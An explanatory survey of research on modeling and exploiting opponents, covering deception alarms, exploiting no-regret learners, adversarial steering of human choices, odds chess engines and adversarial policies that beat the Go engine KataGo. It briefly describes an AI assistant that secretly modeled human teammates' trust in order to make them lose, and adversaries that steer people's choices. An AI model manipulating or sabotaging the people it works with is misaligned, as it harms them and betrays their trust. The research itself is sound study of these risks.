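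### Refusing to deal with an opponent you can't explain

Even a receiver that can't model the deceiver's strategy can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver an alarm that compares the game so far with simulated games against each kind of sender the receiver can model. The alarm makes two checks in every round.

One check tests whether the offers look typical of that kind of sender. The receiver uses gzip, a file-compression program, to compress both the sequence of offers and the simulated sequences. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If a sender makes the same low offer ten times in a row, the sequence shrinks far more than a random sender's usually would, even though a random sender is just as likely to produce that exact sequence as any other.

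The receiver also checks whether its total earnings are in the normal range for that kind of sender. This check is harder for a deceiver to get around, because any profit from the deception leaves the receiver with less than it expects.

If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it is facing something it doesn't understand and refuses all further offers. The receiver loses whatever the sender had offered each time it refuses, so the threat is a form of commitment. In the zero-sum game, the alarm triggers a maximin strategy instead. With this defense, the bluffer went back to straightforward play against the level-3 player, and both sides got 0.

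The deceiver can still pretend to be random when the receiver has an alarm, but doing so is less profitable. It can simulate the receiver's reasoning, including the alarm, so it knows what will set the alarm off. To avoid that, it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. When every offer that would still look random would leave it worse off, it lets the alarm go off and the game ends. With one choice of settings, the alarm reduced the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. A deceiver with a minimum of 0.5 could profit only when the settings were loose, and otherwise it avoided playing.

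A smaller gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earns more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two checks. Against the deceiver with a minimum of 0.1, some combinations reduced the receiver's earnings only slightly compared with having no alarm, but others cut them by more than half.

The alarm also goes off by mistake. With strict settings, the receiver often decided that a random sender wasn't random and refused to deal with it. Accepting everything from such a sender would have earned the receiver 0.5 a round on average, and refusing gained it nothing, because a random sender doesn't respond to threats. The earnings check can also go off when the receiver earns more than expected, so an unusually generous partner may trigger it. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia.

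No combination of settings was best against all of the senders. The best choice depends on how often the receiver expects to meet a deceiver, and the alarm can't provide that estimate.

### Language models that model their opponents

In all these simulations, the researchers set how deeply each player could reason. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated that depth from how people and language models played. In one experiment, 184 people played rock-paper-scissors for 40 rounds against each of three bots, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. Each copy of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, played 40 rounds against only one bot, so the researchers combined the results in threes to make 188 players comparable to the people.

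GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three bots. As the bots got deeper, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. DeepSeek, another language model, scored lower than people overall and did much worse against the deeper bots.

The researchers fitted a model to the players' choices to estimate the probability each player seemed to assign, in each round, to each possible depth of its opponent. By the last round against each bot, both people and GPT-5 gave the correct level a probability above the one in three expected by chance. GPT-5's beliefs were more accurate than people's at all three levels, with the largest difference for the level-2 bot. The comparison for that bot includes only players whom the model classed as able to reason one level above it, which was 174 of the 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of the 184 people. Because it leaves out most of the people, it probably understates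 GPT-5's lead.

However, the conditions favored GPT-5, which could see the last ten rounds each time it chose, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to decide. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 was reasoning about depth. A bot that always reasons at the same level responds to its opponent's moves in regular ways, so a player good at finding patterns could learn to beat it without thinking about levels. That might explain why level-1 programs best fitted even the stronger language models in Wang and colleagues' study. Players who more often matched their depth to the bot's also did not score significantly higher.

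GPT-5 had no clear advantage over people in the second experiment, earning about as much as they did. The experiment used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and the models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices affected their expectations.

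Sohail and colleagues also had three other models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned more as a result, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, yet its earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents a round. The models may have gained partly by becoming harder to predict. DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds before the prediction step was added, which is easy for an employer to exploit, but worked in about 40% of rounds afterward.

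Language models also try to exploit opponents without being told to. In Lin and Hou (2026), *Readable Minds*, three copies of the language model Claude played 100-hand sessions of Texas Hold'em poker against each other. In some sessions they could keep notes between hands, and in some they had advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions with each combination.

The agents that could keep notes used them to describe their opponents. They also departed more often from a standard style of entering few hands but betting them aggressively. Among the agents with strategy advice, those with notes followed this style in 67% of their decisions before the first shared cards, compared with 79% for those without notes. Only agents with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. One wrote that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (the fourth shared card), then raised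 with a weak hand in three successive betting rounds until its opponent folded.

It isn't clear that these departures won the agents more chips. The final gap between the richest and poorest players was roughly 45,000 chips with notes and 22,500 without, but with so few sessions the difference wasn't statistically significant. A larger gap also doesn't show that the winner had the best model of the other players. When the agents described how an opponent differed from the rest of the table, they got the direction right only 55.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Their more emphatic descriptions did tend to be about opponents who played unusually, so the notes contained some information.

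## What is gained by knowing how an opponent learns?

An opponent that learns from experience drops moves that do badly, so a trick that works once may soon stop working. But a player who knows the opponent's learning rule can choose what it learns. How much the player gains from this depends on the game and the rule, and researchers have worked out much of the answer for a family of algorithms called no-regret learners.

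A learner's regret is what its best single action would have earned if played in every round, minus what the learner earned. For example, if the best action would have earned 300 over 1,000 rounds and the learner earned 290, its regret is 10, or 0.01 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the total the action would have earned so far and the step size η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to experience.

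The definition of regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded if the learner had played differently.

### What anyone can get from a no-regret learner

The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy, possibly a randomized one, to which the other player then best-responds. In the trust game, Bob announced such a strategy by using a robot that cooperated with probability 5/6, and the roughly $33,000 it earned him is his Stackelberg value.

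Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under a mild condition on the payoffs, a player they call the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. Suppose Alice is a no-regret learner and Bob sets the robot's probability at 0.85, slightly above 5/6. Trusting then earns Alice $2,000 per round on average, so each round she declines adds $2,000 to her regret. She can therefore decline in only a vanishing share of rounds, and Bob averages close to $32,000. Bob needs to know the payoffs, but not which algorithm Alice uses.

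Knowing the algorithm is worth something extra only if it lets the optimizer beat the Stackelberg value. In three cases it can't do so by more than an amount that vanishes per round:

- the game is zero-sum, or the two payoffs always add up to the same constant;
- the learner has only two actions, as Alice does; or
- the learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard, no swap regret, which is explained below.

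### Training the learner, then switching

Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose total so far is well behind the best total. An optimizer can predict such a learner's next move just by keeping the same totals. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this is worth a lot. With a bonus of 0.1 in the top left cell, the payoffs are:

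| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays Top** | optimizer 0, learner 0.1 | optimizer −2, learner −1 | optimizer −2, learner 0 |
| **Optimizer plays Bottom** | optimizer 0, learner −1 | optimizer −2, learner 1 | optimizer 2, learner 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of -2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no response gives the optimizer more than 0 on average, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

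Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–500** | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| **501–550** | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
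| **551–1,000** | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 2 |

In the second half, Mid would give the learner 1 in every round. But Mid's total fell to −500 in the first half and would take the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right instead. The optimizer gets 900 in total, or 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. As the bonus for Left shrinks, the optimizer's average gets closer to 1 per round.

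The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. The optimizer didn't have to watch the learner, because it could write down the whole plan before the first round.

### A seller who gives the product away first

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, had already found a similar trick in auctions. In their example, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, an average of 50 cents. The buyer knows the item's value each round but must decide whether to bid before seeing the price. It decides based on how bidding paid off in past rounds when the item had the same value.

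If there are 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller $300. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $1 after that:

- When the item is worth $1, the buyer never loses by bidding and always bids.
- When it is worth 50 cents, bidding gains 50 cents a time in the first half and loses 50 cents a time in the second. The total stays positive until the very end, so the buyer keeps bidding.
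- When it is worth 25 cents, bidding gains 25 cents a time and then loses 75 cents a time. The total reaches zero at round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns $1 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400, for a total of $400. With more bidding options and carefully timed price changes, it can extract almost all of the $600 the items are worth to the buyer. The same auction works regardless of the buyer's values and how often each occurs, so a seller who knows how the buyer learns doesn't need to know what the buyer is willing to pay. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several mean-based buyers.

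The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. Braverman and colleagues argue that only somebody who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying $1 for something worth 50 cents.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is better protected, but not completely. In the example, the seller can still earn $350 by charging buyers what they bid and lowering the minimum bid from 50 to 25 cents after the first 400 rounds. Such a buyer is closer to those in real advertising auctions, where overbidding makes no sense. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid roughly as no-regret learners would. But a seller may not be able to exploit them in this way, because the evidence doesn't show that they are mean-based.

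### Learning rules that resist

A learner has swap regret if it would have done better by replacing one of its actions with another throughout the game. In the 1,000-round game, the learner would have earned 450 more by replacing Right with Mid, so its swap regret is 450 even though its ordinary regret is zero. The optimizer can't do better than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, which efficient algorithms can achieve.

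*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved the converse. If an algorithm can have swap regret R, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

A learner can be protected without out-thinking the optimizer. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that it is enough to make calibrated forecasts of the optimizer's moves and best-respond to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the optimizer plays Bottom in about 70% of the rounds in which the learner gave it a 70% chance. A calibrated learner couldn't keep expecting Top while the optimizer played Bottom 500 times in a row.

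Learners with private information, like the buyer in the auction, need more protection. Mansour and colleagues show that keeping swap regret low separately for each value the item might have isn't enough. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did when the item was worth 25 cents, and stop at round 800. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also avoids this kind of regret, and the seller can't earn more against it than it would by charging the best fixed price. According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), researchers in 2025 found a necessary and sufficient condition for this protection in a wider class of games, along with efficient algorithms that meet it.

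The protection can take a long time to work. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a game in which the optimizer's earnings fall very slowly towards the Stackelberg value. The protection also doesn't guarantee the learner a good payoff. Even when Alice has no swap regret, Bob can get about $32,000 per round while she gets $2,000.

### What is left in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the optimizer's total can exceed the value of the game by at most the learner's regret. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) asked how much of that regret an optimizer can collect if it knows the payoffs and the learner's exact algorithm. They studied regularized learners, such as multiplicative weights. These algorithms favor the actions with the highest total payoffs so far, but a penalty keeps them from committing to one action too quickly.

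The optimizer has two ways to profit. One is to play its maximin strategy in every round. If some of the learner's actions are bad responses to this strategy, the learner loses payoff until it stops using them. This takes longer when the learner's step size η is smaller, and the optimizer's total gain is proportional to 1/η.

In matching pennies, every response to a fair coin is equally good, so waiting gains nothing. The optimizer can instead keep the learner moving back and forth. Suppose the optimizer wins when the coins match, the stake is a dollar, and the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. The optimizer first shows heads and breaks even on average, because the learner is equally likely to show either side. Tails would have won for the learner, so the learner shows tails with probability 55% in the next round. The optimizer now shows tails too and wins 10 cents on average.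 Over the two rounds, heads and tails would have earned the learner the same total, so its probabilities return to 50% and the optimizer can start over with heads. Alternating this way wins an average of 5 cents per round, and the gain is roughly proportional to η.

A learner therefore loses money in one way if it reacts slowly and in the other if it reacts quickly. In a game of T rounds, the learner does best with a step size of about 1/√T, and the optimizer's total gain is then proportional to √T. In the matching pennies example, that is about $50 over 10,000 rounds, or half a cent per round, and $500 over a million rounds, or a twentieth of a cent per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating works in most large games with random payoffs, but the gain they can guarantee is tiny, about a millionth of η per round for one standard learner when each player has three actions.

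An optimizer that alternates heads and tails is also completely predictable. Shannon's machine would soon have noticed the pattern and won every round.

### Steering people's choices

A neural network can learn to imitate how people choose, even though their learning rule isn't known. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the first network towards a goal. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

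| Task | People used to train the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing between two squares** | 484 | 157 | 70% chose as the adversary wanted, on average per trial, against an expected 50% |
| **Pressing or not pressing a key** | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| **Trust game** | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

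In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

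The adversary's success depended on having the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human choices steered that network to the target 76% of the time and Q-learners only 55%.

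In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90% of the 350 trials, and do nothing when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It placed the rare shape more often towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread out its appearances enough that people didn't become alert. It used the same general plan for everyone and received no information about how each person was responding. It caused about two extra errors per person among participants who made fewer than 32 errors.

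In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair adversary, which aimed to equalize earnings, also built trust early but then repaid in proportion to the investment.

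*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 reanalysis by George, Iyer and colleagues, looked for what the adversary had changed in people's decision-making. They fitted much smaller networks, with four internal units, and worked out where a person's preference would settle if the same outcome kept repeating. In the two-squares task, the adversary significantly changed only the responses to unrewarded choices. For one square, the preference moved from the equivalent of a 44% chance of choosing an option to 75%. This pattern would make sense if the adversary had mainly taught people to keep going after a disappointment. In the key-pressing task, responses to both shapes changed.

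George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that a person's starting point predicted how susceptible they were (correlation −0.60). The second result may be weaker than it looks, because random noise alone would produce a negative correlation if the researchers measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point.

### How far the laboratory results carry

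Steering of this kind may not even require a detailed model of human choice. The two-squares task comes from a research competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on a hunch that people like regular patterns. The program rewarded the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the trained adversary. The steering also cost them money, since those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6.

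Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their program beat every other entry in the competition, which had 3,521 participants. But Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude from the competition that quantitative models of choice were the most successful approach. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though a simple rule of thumb evidently came close to the best result.

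These experiments show that somebody who controls the feedback can use a model built from other people's behavior to shift a person's choices without offering better rewards overall. They are much weaker evidence of how far anyone could steer people in everyday life. The participants had cents at stake and no reason to suspect an opponent. They had no other source of information about the two squares, whereas a shopper can compare prices, ask a friend or leave. On the other hand, a company doesn't have to place equal rewards on both options, and it may have years of data about each customer. In a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering."

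*Learning to Lie* describes a richer task, a trivia game in which three people worked with an AI assistant that was secretly trying to make them lose. By modeling how their trust in it changed, the assistant harmed the team's results. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their own program in the two-squares task. This is a reason not to expect 70% outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that adaptive steering would fail there, because most nudges don't adapt to each person's choices as the program did.

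## Can knowing an opponent's mistakes outweigh a large handicap?

A player who starts far behind can still win by steering the game towards positions where the opponent tends to make mistakes. In odds chess, for example, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. They would almost certainly lose against perfect play, so they depend on the opponent's mistakes.

Ordinary chess engines are surprisingly bad at using an opponent's mistakes to overcome a large handicap. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), before 2023 even the best engines playing with a handicap couldn't consistently beat people rated above 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player. They struggled because an engine plans for the best replies it can find. Joshi worked with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates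 the chances of winning, and a search then explores continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. A short search misses many of the opponent's best replies, so in effect it treats the opponent as fallible. A long search finds those replies, and then every continuation looks lost for the engine, including the ones a human opponent would find difficult.

Joshi's fix, search-contempt, stops improving the opponent's replies early in the search. Suppose a trap has one correct reply, and a quick look divides the opponent's replies 60–40 between a natural mistake and the correct move. An ordinary search would soon notice the mistake and switch almost entirely to the correct move, which makes the trap look useless. Search-contempt keeps the 60–40 split while it continues to search deeply for Leela's own moves. These are the win rates against a fixed opponent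 when Leela played without its queen:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 23% | 37% |
| **800** | 35% | 58% |
| **20,000** | 25% | 82% |

With search fixed at 20,000 positions, changing the model of the opponent more than tripled the win rate. Against people online, search-contempt gained about 150 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A player with a 150-point advantage scores about 70% on average. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that each pawn of material is worth roughly 70 points in odds games, so the gain was equivalent to about two pawns.

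### Preparing Leela for human opponents

Leela's developers had already tried a simpler approach, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). The "contempt" setting uses the difference between the players' ratings to adjust Leela's estimates of the chances of a win, draw or loss. For knight odds, the developers suggested settings that describe a 2700-rated player facing a 2450-rated one. Leela then values complicated positions more highly, because the stronger player is more likely to win them. The setting doesn't change which moves the network suggests, so it needs a search of at least 10,000 positions to work properly.

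Contempt worked less well as the handicap grew. The networks had learned from normal games, and when the bishops were missing, Leela played as if they were still on the board. The developers therefore trained a network specifically for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games, in which Leela used contempt and played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network could judge which positions would be difficult for such an opponent without relying on contempt, and it needed less search to find reasonable moves. It gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman knight odds and beat him with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, in games where each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

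Some of Leela's moves in odds games are objectively poor. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes a game in which Leela worsens its position by retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, since exchanges make it easier for the player with the extra piece to win. Leela also chooses pawn structures that people have little experience with. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish such moves, so exploiting people in this way makes Leela easier to exploit.

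### How people did with an extra rook

On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which is the result expected of a player rated 2321. Each person had a classical time limit of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Many of the players were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest, so Leela's performance may have been even stronger.

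Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%. The chess site Lichess calculates this score by using the engine Stockfish to judge how much each move harmed the player's chances. Some people lost with 90–92%, and some drew with up to 94%. The 97% figure partly reflects the starting position, since anyone who begins a rook ahead and wins has probably avoided serious mistakes. The losing scores are more informative because they show that people could play well for most of a game and still lose. Leela won mainly through complicated tactics that players of this level can usually work out with enough time. The people who won simplified the position into a winning endgame.

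Leela did much better in faster games. Again playing without a rook, it won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Its performance rating was 2909, about 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better in classical chess than in blitz, so extra time may help them even more in odds games. The developers estimate that at classical time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The best grandmasters are rated well above both levels, so they should be able to win if they have enough time.

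A larger handicap also helped one of the world's best blitz players less than he expected. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost one blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. The hardware had improved between the matches, which may be part of the reason the rook didn't help him more. Nakamura drew a match with an extra queen at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

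Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that the engine's developers offered early that year to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, so the developers allowed an extra second per move. Several days later the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The next best player scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to breaking even. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why one extra second mattered. In March the developers announced a second challenge, in which Leela plays without both knights and there is no extra time per move.

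Leela doesn't model the particular person it is playing. At most it uses their rating, which can be wrong. In Jerusalem it played as if every opponent were good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allowed an early draw when the opening went badly. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and sometimes lost, so Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players (2417) than against the whole field. With a better model of the weaker players, Leela might have avoided those draws.

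### Beating a superhuman Go engine

Leela is prepared for people's mistakes, but it is also much better at chess than the people it plays. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. A program that plays Go badly has beaten a superhuman one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine.

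The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When planning a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, which is consistent with Vinge's principle. The adversary could run the network on any position but could not inspect its inner workings.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

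The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched engine, and it found a different flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

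The adversary didn't win by searching further ahead, since searching more than 600 steps per move gave it no benefit. Its model of KataGo was also fairly crude because it predicted the moves KataGo would make if KataGo didn't search. The adversary wasn't good at Go either. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, though it was at a disadvantage because it modeled Wang as a version of KataGo.

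Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any normal opponent. Pelrine had no access to KataGo's network and didn't need to predict each move, because knowing that KataGo would misjudge the safety of a ring was enough.

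### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the repaired engine. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In each case they trained new adversaries against the repaired engine:

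| Repair | Search steps per move by the repaired engine | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Added positions, December 2023 version** | 512 | 91% |
| **Added positions, May 2024 version** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of training against new adversaries** | 512 | 81% |
| **A different kind of network, a vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring attack. People can hardly tell some of these apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but an engine that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

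The repairs did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training* also reports that, after the nine rounds of training, the adversary that won 81% of games when the engine had 512 steps to think won only 4% at 4,096 steps. More thinking time protected the engine, as it protects people playing Leela. But a different adversary still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another attempted repair, which comb, in one network, the usual layers that mainly process nearby points with transformer layers that can compare distant parts of the board. In tests on 24 games from the original attack, this reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new adversary would be a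 much harder test.

By March 2026, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Ring-shaped groups of stones can interact with other groups in too many ways for training to cover them all, and the usual shortcuts for judging whether a group is safe fail on rings. People sometimes misjudge these groups too, but they can usually learn the idea from a few examples.

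According to the KataGo training site, the project began switching its main training run to transformers in August 2026, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same flaw, so switching alone may not remove it.

### The advantage of a fixed opponent

The adversary could beat a much better player because KataGo stayed the same while the adversary learned, as in Brand and Dowe's result about matching pennies. If KataGo had been able to learn during the attack, the adversary would have had to keep finding new attacks. Over nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train defences against them. They suggest that an engine which updates itself while under attack might be better protected. Overseers who can test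 a fixed AI system repeatedly have the same kind of advantage as the adversary.

People can also study Leela, which doesn't learn from one game to the next. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, but said that earlier practice against Leela at queen odds had helped. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* uses a 250-year-old opening line. The players in Jerusalem each had only two games in the match. By then, Leela's odds bots had played about a million games online, and the developers had repeatedly improved them.

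Being able to study a fixed opponent doesn't guarantee finding its weaknesses. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring flaw before their program found it. After that, people used the flaw to beat several other top Go engines.

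## Does the better modeler get the better deal?

Both sides can gain in trade, unlike in chess or Go. A seller who knows more about its buyers can make sales it would otherwise miss, but the buyers may still end up with less.

Suppose a product costs the seller nothing to supply, and each buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The seller names a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. A seller who can't tell buyers apart has to charge everyone the same price p. A buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller earns an average of p(100 − p)/100 per buyer. This is highest at p = 50, where half the buyers accept and the seller earns $25 per buyer. Those who accept would have paid up to $75 on average, so their average gain is $25, or $12.50 counting the half who decline.

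A seller who knows every buyer's reservation price charges each buyer exactly that price. Everyone buys, the seller earns $50 per buyer on average, and the buyers gain nothing. The total gain per buyer rises from $37.50 to $50 because people who would pay less than $50 now get the product too.

Buyers can benefit when the seller knows only roughly what they would pay. If the seller learns only whether a buyer would pay more than $50, it still charges the upper half $50 but charges the lower half $25. Nobody pays more than before, and some people who wouldn't have bought now do. But if the seller can sort buyers into four equal groups by how much they would pay, it charges the top group $75, and buyers as a whole do worse than when the seller knew nothing about them.

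| What the seller knows about each buyer | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| **Which half they are in** | $31.25 | $15.63 | $46.88 |
| **Which quarter they are in** | $39.06 | $10.16 | $49.22 |
| **Their exact reservation price** | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |

The seller profits from its knowledge only because it can name a final price. If the buyer instead made the take-it-or-leave-it offer and knew the product cost nothing to supply, the buyer could offer one cent and the seller would gain nothing from its knowledge.

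### Personalized pricing in practice

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested this kind of pricing with ZipRecruiter, a website that helps firms find job candidates. In 2015, the site offered 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Each customer had already described its business and the job it wanted to fill. Dubé and Misra used 12 of these details, such as the location and whether the job came with medical benefits, to estimate how each customer would respond to any price.

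ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, but the most profitable single price was $327. Personalized prices, which ranged from $126 to $6,292, would raise expected revenue by another 19%. Although 63% of customers would be offered less than $327, customers' total surplus (what they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay) would fall by 25%, because a minority would lose far more than the others gained.

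In the example above, perfect knowledge increased the total gain. At ZipRecruiter, the total would fall, since customers would lose about $24 each on average and the company would gain less than $8. This is probably because its predictions were imperfect, so some very high prices would drive away customers who would have paid $327. Capping prices at $499 would reduce the customers' loss to 2% and still earn the company 8% more than the best single price.

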